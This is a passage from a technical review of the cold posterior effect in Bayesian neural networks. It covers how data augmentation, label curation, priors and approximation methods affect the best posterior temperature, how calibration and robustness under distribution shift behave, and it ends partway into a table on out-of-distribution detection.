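This T* is above 1, whereas the experiments with networks favour T below 1. Bachmann and colleagues explain that the two results differ only in how they count the data. The formula counts nB separate examples, which is too many. Standard code counts n, which is equivalent to setting T = B in the formula, so the right temperature on the code's scale is T*/B. In the example this is 0.55, a cold posterior.

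The example illustrates the correlation well but omits the reason for using augmentation. A network trained on altered photographs learns which changes to ignore, whereas the example's copies only add noise to a known number. Ten of them together hold about 91% of the information in the original measurement.

For regression with a network, Bachmann and colleagues show that the errors on two copies of the same input have correlation

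$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+v}$$

where σ² is now the noise in the target and v is the variance of the change in the true function's output when the input is altered. If the function ignores the alteration, v is zero, the correlation is 1, and all the copies together count as one example. The standard code is then correct and needs no cooling. They inferred that networks designed to ignore certain alterations should show a weaker cold posterior effect.

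To test this, they built a ResNet-20 with group convolutions, which make a network respond in nearly the same way to an image and its flipped or quarter-turned versions. When they added quarter-turns to the augmentation, the best temperature fell significantly for an ordinary ResNet-20 but barely moved for the modified network. They then removed the modified network's remaining sensitivity to flips and quarter-turns as far as they could and trained it with only those augmentations. It did almost as well without cooling as at its best temperature. Adding random rotations of up to 10°, which the network was not designed to handle, brought back the need for cooling. The formula concerns the true function, whereas the experiments varied the network, so they match only qualitatively. Still, none of these results would be expected if the prior's variance were the only cause. Tempering the likelihood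 alone also gave the same best temperature as cooling the whole posterior, which again suggests that the problem lies in the likelihood when augmentation is on.

### Augmentation with a valid likelihood

In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) argue that augmentation does not enlarge the dataset. A photograph can be rotated by infinitely many angles, so if each rotation counted as an example, the data would overwhelm any prior. Treating the copies as independent would be valid only if a different person labelled each one, but in practice one person labels the original.

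They wanted to know whether the effect would survive a proper treatment of augmentation. Their models average the network's output over the augmented copies and compare the result with the single label. This is a valid likelihood because the class probabilities sum to one. One can average either the probabilities or the logits. Suppose a network gives one copy the logits (10, −10) and another (−1, 1). The average logits are (4.5, −4.5), which give the first class a probability of 99.99%. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives it about 56%. Averaging probabilities therefore penalises a network much more when its predictions differ between copies.

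The average over unlimited random copies can only be estimated, so Nabarro and colleagues used eight copies at a time, which gives a close lower bound on the log-likelihood. They also ran a version with eight alterations fixed in advance, which let them compute the likelihood exactly. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, the cold posterior effect was largely absent without augmentation and present with the standard augmentation method. It persisted in three of the four new models. The exception, which averaged logits over the fixed alterations, predicted much worse than the others. The best result came from averaging probabilities over random copies at T = 0.001.

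Nabarro and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Izmailov and colleagues. Under Bayes' rule, T = 1 is guaranteed to give the best predictions only if the model is right, and augmentation improves predictions so much that the right model presumably includes it. They therefore tentatively suggest that the absence of the cold posterior effect in networks trained without augmentation is the artefact, and they consider curated labels or a bad prior as possible causes of the effect itself.

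Kapoor and colleagues answer that the new likelihood may describe poorly how labels arise, since nobody labels a photograph by considering all its possible alterations. They find it odd to call a model wrong on the grounds that it does not need tempering. Bachmann and colleagues object that Nabarro and colleagues' model treats the copies as the hidden source of the original image, when the copies come from the original. The experiment does show that the effect is not simply caused by a likelihood that fails to sum to one. It does not rule out undercounting, since the averaged models still give each photograph the weight of a single label.

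### Testing one cause at a time

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, looked for a setting with no cold posterior effect and then introduced the suspected causes separately. They trained ResNet-20 without data augmentation on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using Wenzel and colleagues' sampler. T = 1 was close to the best temperature on both datasets. Both are curated, so ordinary curation was evidently not enough to produce the effect. They measured the effect's strength by dividing the test NLL at the best temperature by the test NLL at T = 1, so a lower ratio means a larger benefit from cooling.

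To test the effect of curation, Noci et al. trained a network on part of the data and used it in place of human labellers. For each remaining image, they drew S labels at random from the network's predicted probabilities and kept the image only if all S agreed, as in Aitchison's theory. Curating only the training set caused no cold posterior effect, but curating the test set as well did. Aitchison had found the same dependence on the test set in artificial data.

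**Augmentation.** Switching it on produced the effect on both datasets.

Noci and colleagues tested the prior as Wenzel and colleagues had, by shrinking the training set to give the prior more influence. They drew random subsets of SVHN with between 4,096 and 32,768 images and kept the number of training steps the same. Cooling helped more on the smaller subsets, without any augmentation or extra curation. They call this a strong indication that the prior is at fault, and point out that curation should require the same temperature whatever the subset size.

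That last argument concerns the best temperature, which is a different quantity from the benefit of cooling. If every label had too little weight, whatever the reason, cooling would also help most when labels were scarce, because a large number of labels can make up for the low weight of each. The subset experiment is therefore consistent with a bad prior but does not rule out a weak likelihood. Kapoor and colleagues suggest another explanation, that very small datasets leave the posterior too spread out along some directions in weight space.

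A toy problem gives more direct evidence about the prior. Noci and colleagues generated points from two overlapping round clouds, for which the ideal boundary is a straight line. They trained a network with one hidden layer, which can easily represent such a boundary, yet the cold posterior effect appeared and again grew as the dataset shrank. With 32 points, the average boundary looked simpler at T = 0.01 than at T = 1. Noci and colleagues suspect that the standard Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions. If so, cooling shifts the posterior towards simpler functions, as warming did in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, where the prior favoured simple models and the data pulled the posterior towards complicated ones.

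### Priors modelled on trained networks

If the Gaussian prior is bad, a better one should reduce the effect. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked for one by training networks with SGD and no prior, then examining the weights. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with many values near zero and a few very large ones. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, neighbouring weights in a filter tended to have similar values. ResNet-20 showed this pattern in all its layers, more strongly in the later ones.

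They turned each observation into a prior. For heavy tails, they used the Laplace and Student's t distributions. For the spatial pattern, they used a Gaussian in which two weights a distance d apart in the same filter have correlation e^(−d). The correlation is 0.37 between adjacent weights and 0.06 between opposite corners of a 3 × 3 filter.

The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10.

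| Network and data | Heavy-tailed prior | Correlated prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | Better error and NLL in nearly all cases; effect gone or reversed | |
| Small convolutional, digits and clothing | Effect gone, but mostly worse predictions than a Gaussian | Slightly better predictions; effect about the same |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Weaker effect, but worse predictions | Better predictions, mainly at low T; stronger effect |

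Only the fully connected networks behave as the bad-prior theory predicts, with better predictions at T = 1 and no further gain from cooling. But Kapoor and colleagues note that cooling the Gaussian version of these networks had improved accuracy on the clothing pictures by only about 0.25 percentage points. In the convolutional networks, heavy tails remove the effect mainly by making cold posteriors worse, which does not improve predictions.

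The ResNet result fits the theory least well, because a prior that improves predictions also strengthens the cold posterior effect. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that very cold ResNets overfit and that the correlated prior reduces this overfitting, so it helps most at low temperatures. When they turned off data augmentation, the difference between T = 1 and colder posteriors almost disappeared. This suggests that the likelihood is responsible for the effect, but they caution that an untested prior might still improve predictions and remove it.

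The prior made little difference under HMC without data augmentation, and Cheng and colleagues later found the same with approximations that need less compute. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC at T = 1 beat SGD at every prior variance they tried. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior and 86.6% with a Gaussian prior.

In the convolutional networks and ResNets, Fortuin and colleagues found that cooling improved calibration on the clothing images but worsened it on the digits and on CIFAR-10, although Wenzel and colleagues had reported a better ECE on CIFAR-10 after cooling. Calibration results are hard to interpret partly because the measures respond to different errors. Nabarro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns 0.001% to an event that happens 0.1% of the time. The forecast is too low by a factor of 100, which greatly reduces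 the log-likelihood when the event occurs but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the ECE.

### Several sufficient causes

By the end of 2022, most of these researchers accepted that more than one thing can cause a cold posterior effect. Augmentation alone can cause it, and so can heavy curation of both training and test data. None of the proposed causes is necessary, because the effect has appeared in at least one experiment without each of them. The small SVHN subsets had no augmentation, the toy clouds had no curation, and Adlam and colleagues' regression had neither a wrong prior nor an inexact posterior.

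Noci and colleagues therefore expected no simple fix. They added that researchers had designed augmentation, batch normalisation and the usual starting weights for single networks. Cooling makes a Bayesian network behave more like a single network, so they found it unsurprising that cooling improves its predictions. A paper by Bachmann and colleagues, which shares three authors with the Noci paper, presented augmentation as one cause among several.

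Kapoor and colleagues agreed that the cold posterior effect has no single cause, but they saw a common mechanism because augmentation, curation and the prior all affect the amount of label noise assumed in the model. They also attributed the great majority of practical cases to augmentation. The two groups still disagreed about the film reviews. Noci and colleagues counted them as a case of the effect without augmentation, while Kapoor and colleagues replied that experiments with HMC had shown no effect there.

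## 2022 to 2026: when accuracy and calibration want different temperatures

Researchers usually measured the benefit of cooling by accuracy or NLL, and calibration did not always improve when those did. Cooling tends to raise confidence by reducing disagreement among the networks, which improves calibration as long as their averaged prediction is underconfident. Once confidence exceeds accuracy, further cooling makes calibration worse, even if accuracy is still rising.

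These invented figures show the pattern for a two-class problem in which the classifier has the same confidence on every input:

| Temperature | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.526 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 84% | 0.06 | 0.457 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 85% | 0.12 | 0.552 |

Accuracy is best at T = 0.01, while ECE and NLL are best at T = 0.1. Calibration is better at T = 0.1 than at T = 1 but worse at T = 0.01 than at either, so whether cooling appears to help depends on which temperatures are compared. This may partly explain why Wenzel and colleagues and Fortuin and colleagues reported conflicting ECE results on CIFAR-10.

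Using two temperatures removes the conflict in the table. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the coldest classifier's confidence from 97% to 85% without changing any predicted class. Its ECE is then zero, and its NLL is 0.423, lower than in any row of the table. Most of the research below adjusts only the temperature of the posterior.

### Cooling helps when the posterior underfits

A misspecified model can do better with warming than with cooling, as Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions did. In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Yijie Zhang and colleagues argue that misspecification produces the cold posterior effect only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits. A posterior underfits, in their sense, if some other posterior has both a lower training loss and a lower test loss. The training loss is the NLL of the individual networks on the training data, averaged over the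 posterior, and the test loss is the NLL of the averaged prediction on new data.

Their argument looks at how each loss changes as 1/T increases. For a tempered posterior, the slope of the training loss is

$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[-\tfrac1n\log p(D\mid\theta)\Big]=-\tfrac1n\,\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]$$

A variance is never negative, so cooling lowers the training loss unless every weight setting fits the data equally well. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two settings with log-likelihoods of −10 and −12, which have a variance of 1. Raising 1/T by 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better setting by e^0.2, or 1.22. The average log-likelihood rises from −11 to −10.9, which matches the formula.

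If a little cooling also lowers the test loss, both losses have fallen, so the posterior at T = 1 was underfitting. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not say why a posterior underfits. The slope of the test loss is more informative:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\,\text{test NLL}=-\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta}\left[\log p(D\mid\theta),\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\frac{p(y\mid x,\theta)}{p_T(y\mid x,D)}\right]$$

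Here p_T is the averaged prediction at temperature T. The fraction is above 1 when a network gives the true label of a new example more probability than the average does. Cooling therefore helps if the networks that fit the training data best also tend to predict new data better than the average does. If they tend to predict it worse, the posterior is overfitting and warming helps.

Zhang and colleagues also show that slightly cooling or warming the posterior would fail to help if and only if updating it on one more example would, on average, leave its fit to the original training data unchanged. A network meets this condition if it is flexible enough to fit old and new examples perfectly. A small model with plenty of data nearly meets it, because one more example hardly moves its posterior. In a Bayesian linear regression that assumed too large a noise variance, the cold posterior effect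 was much weaker with 50 data points than with 5.

The neural network experiments trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. A very narrow prior, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, kept the network from fitting the training data and produced a strong cold posterior effect. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 1 greatly reduced the effect. Doubling the logits while keeping the narrow prior, which made the likelihood assume less label noise, also reduced the effect, as did using a larger network. The same account therefore explains the effect under a bad prior or a bad likelihood, since either can prevent a good fit.

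Wenzel and colleagues had found that larger networks needed colder posteriors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the form of cooling, because Wenzel and colleagues raised the prior as well as the likelihood to the power 1/T. This strengthens the prior too, so cooling does not necessarily improve the training loss, and the argument about underfitting no longer applies.

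They have a similar explanation for data augmentation. Useful augmentation makes a network's training loss a better guide to its loss on new data, so giving the training loss more weight helps. As a check, they replaced the usual alterations with pixel scrambling, which destroys an image's local features. Cooling lowered the average test loss of the individual networks under the usual alterations, a cold posterior effect, but raised it when the pixels were scrambled. Variety in the augmented images is therefore not enough to make cooling helpful.

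All of this concerns NLL. A posterior that underfits in this sense can still become overconfident when cooled, and its accuracy and ECE can be best at temperatures other than the one that gives the best NLL.

### A trained network plus noise

Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, measured accuracy, NLL and ECE over a wide range of temperatures. They used the Laplace approximation, which starts from a single trained network and places a Gaussian around its weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply. With H for the matrix of these curvatures and s² for the prior variance, its covariance is

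$$\Big(\tfrac1T H+\tfrac1{s^2}I\Big)^{-1}$$

For a single weight with curvature 90 and prior variance 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.1 at T = 1 and 0.033 at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the Gaussian narrows to a point at the trained network's weights, which allows a cleaner comparison with ordinary training than Wenzel and colleagues' average of 27 networks.

Pitas and Arbel trained ten networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and FashionMNIST. For each network they chose the prior variance from the training data and averaged predictions over 100 draws from the Gaussian. The main runs had no data augmentation, and runs with augmentation on the two CIFAR datasets gave similar results.

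- Accuracy rose quickly as the posterior cooled and then levelled off. The coldest posterior was almost always the most accurate, so the averaging gained nothing over the trained network.
- The best temperature for NLL was below 1, at 1 or above 1, depending on the dataset.
- A warmer posterior could improve ECE, but only at the cost of accuracy. FashionMNIST was the exception.

One might expect this accuracy result from the approximation, because the Gaussian stays centred on the trained weights at every temperature. Warming therefore only adds noise to weights that training has already optimised. The noise softens the predictions, which can correct overconfidence, but it also changes some of the predicted classes. Temperature scaling softens predictions without changing the predicted classes.

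Other Bayesian methods average over networks with different solutions and can outperform a single network, as full-batch HMC did on CIFAR-10. The claim that randomness rarely helps accuracy is therefore much better supported for the Laplace approximation than for Bayesian averaging in general. Pitas and Arbel, however, consider their results consistent with earlier experiments that used samplers.

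Pitas and Arbel also offer a reason why T = 1 need not be best. Bayesian theory describes how the posterior concentrates around the true weights as data accumulate, but researchers judge networks by their performance on new examples. A guarantee about that performance needs something like Catoni's bound, which does not single out T = 1. When they computed the bound for their networks, both the bound and the test error fell as T decreased. They acknowledge that such bounds are often loose, so this result is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about the best value of T.

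Their other theoretical claim is that temperature does more than correct a wrong prior or likelihood. They treat the network as linear around its trained weights and derive an approximate bound. In this bound, T interacts with the curvature of the loss and with the distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior, rather than simply rescaling the noise variance or the prior variance. Two networks with the same prior, likelihood and data can therefore have different test losses at the same T.

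To test this, Pitas and Arbel took ten trained networks with similar training and test errors and gave them all the same prior variance. At some temperatures, the test errors of the ten Laplace approximations differed widely. The spread nearly vanished at very low temperatures, where each approximation reduced to its own trained network, and at very high ones, where they all guessed at random. Pitas and Arbel argue that there should have been no spread at any temperature if temperature only corrected the assumed label noise, which was the same throughout.

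The experiment does show that the best temperature depends on the approximation. It is weaker evidence about the exact posterior, which doesn't depend on where a training run stopped. Label noise could still determine the best temperature for exact inference, and the errors in each Laplace approximation could then shift the best temperature further.

### Why temperature hardly matters in many simpler models

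In much of classical statistics, temperature makes almost no difference to predictions once there is a reasonable amount of data. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved this for tempered posteriors. Their simplest example is a model in which each observation equals an unknown mean plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. With a flat prior, the tempered posterior for the mean has variance T/n, so the forecast for the next observation has variance 1 + T/n:

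| Observations | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.00001 | 1.0001 | 1.001 |

The theorem requires the posterior to concentrate around a single best parameter setting as data accumulate, and nearby settings to give similar predictions. Under these conditions, the forecasts at all temperatures in any fixed range above zero approach the forecast of the best setting, even if the model is incorrect.

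The choice of temperature can matter when the sample is small. Suppose a coin with a 60% chance of heads is tossed three times. All three tosses will be tails in 6.4% of cases, and the best-fitting coin is then one that never lands heads. A forecast at T = 0 would therefore give heads a probability of zero, while a forecast at any higher temperature would keep some of the prior's uncertainty. McLatchie and colleagues found that the choice of temperature still mattered for some simulated datasets of 100 coin tosses.

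The theorem also limits what temperature can do for calibration. Suppose the noise in the Gaussian example really has variance 4 but the model assumes 1, so its forecasts are far too narrow. With 100 observations, tempering could widen them to a variance of 4 only at T = 300, which would make the posterior for the mean much wider than the data justify. With 10,000 observations it would take T = 30,000. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering the likelihood cannot repair the calibration of a misspecified model. They point to a proposal by Wu and Martin to apply the power a second time, to the likelihood used for forecasting. In the Gaussian example, this widens the assumed noise, and T of about 4 is enough.

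Neural networks violate the theorem's conditions. Some violations are harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. The more important violation is that a network with more weights than training examples can fit the data with many functions that disagree on new inputs, as the networks that HMC sampled on CIFAR-10 did. Temperature changes how much each function counts, so it can change the average prediction even with 50,000 training images.

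Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, express the difference with a formula from singular learning theory, which covers models whose parameters the data cannot fully determine. Averaged over training sets, the expected test NLL is approximately

$$\text{best achievable NLL}+\frac{1}{n}\Big[\,T\,(a-b_T)+b_T\Big]$$

where a and b_T are positive numbers that depend on the model and the true distribution. In a correctly specified classical model with d parameters, both equal d/2, so T cancels and the second term is d/(2n). In a neural network they generally differ, and nobody knows how b_T changes with T. The formula explains why temperature could matter for networks, but it does not say which temperature to use.

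### Choosing a temperature from data

The usual way to choose T is a grid search, which samples a separate posterior at each candidate temperature and compares the posteriors on held-out data. Ng and colleagues replace this with one ordinary training run in which T is an extra parameter. They raise the network's class probabilities to the power 1/T, renormalise them, and adjust the weights and T together to maximise the likelihood of the training labels. Training stops when the validation likelihood stops improving. They then sample the posterior once, at the resulting temperature.

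Guo and colleagues' temperature scaling uses the same powered probabilities but keeps the weights frozen. Ng and colleagues found that fitting the weights and the temperature together was essential for choosing a good posterior temperature. They tested the method with Wenzel and colleagues' sampler and compared it with a grid of nine temperatures from 0.001 to 10:

| Test accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with augmentation |
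|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 99.05% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| T = 1 | 99.28% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Fitted T | 99.38% | 89.9% | 92.8% |
| Grid search | 99.32% | 89.9% | 92.8% |

The fitted temperature matched the grid search and took about an eighth of the time on the classification tasks. Most of the benefit came with augmentation. Without it, there was still a mild cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10, where Izmailov and colleagues had found none. The fitted temperature gave a lower squared error than T = 1 on two of three regression datasets and a slightly higher error on the third.

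The method has a weakness in classification. A network can raise its confidence by enlarging its last-layer weights just as well as by lowering T. The likelihood alone therefore cannot determine T, and the fitted value must depend on details such as the starting weights and the stopping point. Ng and colleagues warn that a badly tuned training run can give a poor temperature. Their theoretical support covers only linear regression with Gaussian noise, where this ambiguity does not arise.

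Ng and colleagues also used the powered probabilities in the forecast itself, much as Wu and Martin had proposed. This generally improved the test log-likelihood on the regression datasets and MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10. The two kinds of forecast usually had different best temperatures, so one fitted T could not be expected to suit both. The method is designed to improve log-likelihood, and they leave choosing T for ECE to future work.

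Data-driven choices can behave strangely even in simple models. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a linear regression 1,000 times at sample sizes of up to 5,000. In half of the experiments, the model left out an input that mattered. They compared five ways of choosing the power 1/T:

- SafeBayes, and cross-validation on squared error, settled on a roughly constant temperature as the sample grew.
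- Cross-validation on log-likelihood chose ever higher temperatures when the model lacked an input, with T growing about in proportion to n.
- When the model was correct, cross-validation on log-likelihood chose T = 0 in about half of the runs and an increasingly high temperature in the rest. Splitting the data into a training and a test set did the same whether or not the model was correct.

The Gaussian example suggests why T grows in proportion to n. The missing input makes the data noisier than the model assumes, and the posterior temperature can widen the forecasts only by exaggerating the uncertainty about the coefficients, which takes a T proportional to n. If nearly all temperatures predict equally well, small chance differences between samples determine which one scores best, which would explain the split between zero and very high temperatures. McLatchie and colleagues had also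 seen cross-validation jump to extreme values in small samples, and described choosing a predictively optimal temperature as an ill-defined problem.

Ray and colleagues showed that if T grows more slowly than n, the posterior still approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting parameters, with variance proportional to T/n. If T grows as fast as n, the prior's influence never fades and this result no longer holds. For the posterior mean to be as good an estimate as the best fit, T must grow more slowly than √n. A standard Gaussian prior shifts the posterior mean by an amount of order T/n, while sampling error is of order 1/√n. At n = 10,000 and T = 100, both are about 0.01.

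These guarantees hold even when T depends arbitrarily on the data. They assume a classical model with a unique best fit, so they do not cover neural networks, and they concern the parameters, not the calibration of forecasts. Ray and colleagues also took subsamples of wage data on 28,155 American men. In these subsamples, unlike in the simulations, cross-validation on log-likelihood always chose a temperature of effectively zero, so it is hard to predict which pattern a real dataset will produce.

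### Seven methods and four priors

Pitas and Arbel studied a single approximation, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared seven on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, each with four priors and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. Cheng and colleagues cooled the whole posterior, including the prior.

| Type of method | How it represents the posterior | Effect of cooling | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
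| Mean-field variational (Bayes by Backprop, IVON) | An independent Gaussian for every weight | Strong improvement | Weakest, even at the best temperatures |
| Linearised Laplace | A Gaussian around one trained network | Varies | Good NLL, poor ECE |
| Particles in weight space (SVGD, WGD) | Several networks, pushed towards different weights | Weak | Often equal to SGD or better |
| Particles in function space (two variants) | Several networks, pushed towards different predictions | Slight | Often equal to SGD or better |

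Cheng and colleagues describe the effect of cooling on the Laplace approximation as pronounced in their results but mixed in their conclusion, so its strength probably depends on the dataset and the measure. The Laplace approximation is another case in which two measures, here NLL and ECE, lead to different conclusions about the same predictions.

For the mean-field methods, they suggest that cooling makes up for a known flaw, that independent Gaussians can overestimate predictive variance. The weak effect on particle methods may have a simpler cause. Cooling strengthens the pull towards probable weights relative to the force that keeps the networks apart, but networks that have settled in different regions can stay there, so a very cold set of particles can remain an ensemble, whereas a very cold Gaussian shrinks to a single network.

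Cheng and colleagues kept the settings of the four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student's t) fixed and tested none designed for a particular architecture, so the small differences between them are weak evidence about priors in general. They advise choosing the approximation first, then tuning the temperature, before trying simple alternatives to the Gaussian.

The comparison is more reliable for accuracy than for the trade-off between accuracy and calibration, because they chose the learning rate and batch size with the highest validation accuracy for every combination of method, prior, dataset and temperature. Another setting might have had a much better ECE with nearly the same accuracy. They attribute a spike in the NLL of the Laplace approximation to this procedure.

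### Agents that act on their uncertainty

If overconfidence is harmful, the harm should appear in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) trained a Bayesian version that explores by Thompson sampling. The agent draws a network from the posterior, spends a while taking the actions that network rates highest, and then draws another. If the posterior is too sharp, the agent may never try the best action.

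Agents with colder posteriors nevertheless earned more reward. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 50 runs per temperature. They had tuned the learning rate, prior and likelihood for T = 1 on one of the games, and colder posteriors did better even on that one. T = 0 also had an advantage on Deep Sea, a task designed to be hard without systematic exploration. Their agent still does some exploration at T = 0 because it keeps ten networks in parallel and can draw ones that disagree.

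Better priors narrowed the gap. The weights of trained Q-networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior improved results at T = 1. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks did even better, almost closing the gap in three of the games, but it made little difference at T = 0. Priors mattered little in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but van der Vaart and colleagues used a sampler, and their agent starts with no data and collects its own, so the prior has more influence early on.

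The likelihood was also wrong. Q-learning compares each estimate of future reward with the reward received plus the estimate for the next state, and Bayesian versions usually assume that the differences are Gaussian. Statistical tests rejected this assumption in all 19 environments. When van der Vaart and colleagues instead used a likelihood fitted to the differences from a trained agent, T = 1 beat T = 0 in every MinAtar game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. But agents at both temperatures earned much less reward than with the Gaussian likelihood and the fitted prior, probably because the fitted likelihood has a very sharp peak that makes training difficult. The study measured only reward, so it does not show whether the colder agents' estimates were better or worse calibrated.

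## 2021 to 2026: temperature and unfamiliar inputs

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on data much like their training data. In use, a classifier also receives inputs that differ from that data, and the right response depends on how they differ. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels do not, so a classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a cat "cat". A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no correct label for an aeroplane, and the best it can do is report low confidence. Spotting such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, and cooling affects them differently.

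### Accuracy on corrupted images

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that the nearly exact posterior at T = 1, sampled with HMC, predicted better than SGD on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It also reports results for the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. On these images, the HMC posterior was the least robust of the five methods, and at high intensities a single SGD network predicted better than the average of 720 HMC samples. On the most heavily pixelated images, the average was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%. Approximations to the posterior that take less compute were more robust, so the good results that earlier Bayesian methods had on corrupted images may have come from approximating the posterior badly.

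The paper's only test of cooling used a smaller problem, in which a fully connected network classified handwritten digits with added Gaussian noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, an SGD network was about 60% accurate and a single network from the T = 1 posterior about 20%. Averaging many networks from that posterior makes up for their individual weakness on clean digits but not on noisy ones. At T = 0.001, HMC was about as accurate as SGD. At T = 1, HMC did not match SGD's accuracy even when the prior's variance was changed.

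### Weights that the training data never constrained

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that have no effect during training. In the MNIST digits, many pixels near the border are black (zero) in every image. The network multiplies each first-layer weight attached to such a pixel by zero, so the weight doesn't affect the likelihood and its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes these weights to zero instead.

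The difference appears when a corruption lights up those pixels. Suppose k pixels that were always black now have the value c, and the prior standard deviation of each weight is s. In a cold posterior, the total input to a hidden unit then gains a random term with

$$\text{standard deviation}=c\,s\,\sqrt{kT}$$

With 100 pixels, c = 0.3 and s = 1, this is 3 at T = 1 and 0.3 at T = 0.01. It is zero in the conventionally trained network. Each network drawn from the posterior gets a different random shift, which can be much larger than the part of the signal that identifies the digit.

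The factor √T comes entirely from the prior, because a cold posterior shrinks the prior's variance from s² to Ts². A tempered posterior changes only the likelihood, which does not depend on these weights, so the weights would keep the standard deviation s at every temperature. Tempering should therefore not help with this problem, even where it improves predictions on familiar data as much as cooling does.

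Black pixels are the simplest case. If two pixels always have the same value in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same holds for any linear relationship that all the training inputs satisfy, and extended the result to convolutional networks, where the relationship must hold within small patches of the image. They also added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, which hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the conventionally trained network. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. Noise tends to break linear relationships between pixels, while rotating or shifting an image tends to preserve them. Consistent with this, the Bayesian networks performed best on changes like rotation.

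Cooling helped little. At T = 0.01, it improved accuracy on digits with some kinds of noise but reduced it on brightened and striped images, with no significant gain on average. On CIFAR-10-C, it helped with noise but made only a marginal difference overall. The unconstrained weights are evidently only part of the explanation, because brightening an image also lights up pixels that were black in training, so cooling should have helped there too.

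A more selective remedy from Izmailov and colleagues worked better. It gives the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance αC + εI, where C is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. This prior is narrow only in directions where the training inputs do not vary, whereas reducing the variance in every direction also restricts weights that the network needs. At T = 1, the prior made a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 much more robust, often about as robust as an ensemble of ten conventionally trained networks. But the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than a single conventional network on images with altered contrast, and the new prior alone improved a convolutional network on digits only a little.

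These results concern accuracy, but cooling can also worsen calibration on unfamiliar inputs. Fortuin and colleagues found worse calibration on rotated digits after cooling, and the same happened in their fully connected networks.

### Shifts that occur in practice

Artificial corruptions may not represent the changes in inputs that occur when a classifier is used. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection built around shifts from real applications. The tasks ranged from estimating poverty from images to classifying text. The study did not compare temperatures, but it used a signed calibration error that helps show which way to adjust a temperature. The signed error is the ECE without the absolute values, with each gap taken as accuracy minus confidence. It is negative when predictions are mostly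 overconfident and positive when they are mostly underconfident, in which case making them more confident could improve calibration. The 100 predictions in the earlier three-bin example have an ECE of 0.065 and a signed error of −0.065, because confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but the study found that this rarely mattered, because a given model usually erred in the same direction on nearly all inputs.

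Combining several independently trained Bayesian approximations generally improved both accuracy and calibration under shift, but not for the large pretrained language models that Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned for classification. For these models, variational inference on the last layer was by far the most accurate method, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during training, was the best calibrated. They also found that most of the drop in accuracy on another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, came from batch normalisation rather than from the unfamiliar images, so a poor result under shift does not always mean that the posterior has failed.

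### Recognising an unfamiliar input

HMC did better at detecting unfamiliar images than at classifying corrupted ones. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 could pick out images from two other datasets at T = 1. For the Bayesian average and the deep ensemble (a set of independently trained networks), low confidence in the predicted class was the sign of an unfamiliar image. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method were designed for detection, and the latter measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest training class.

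| AUROC | CIFAR-100 images | SVHN house numbers |
|---|---|---|
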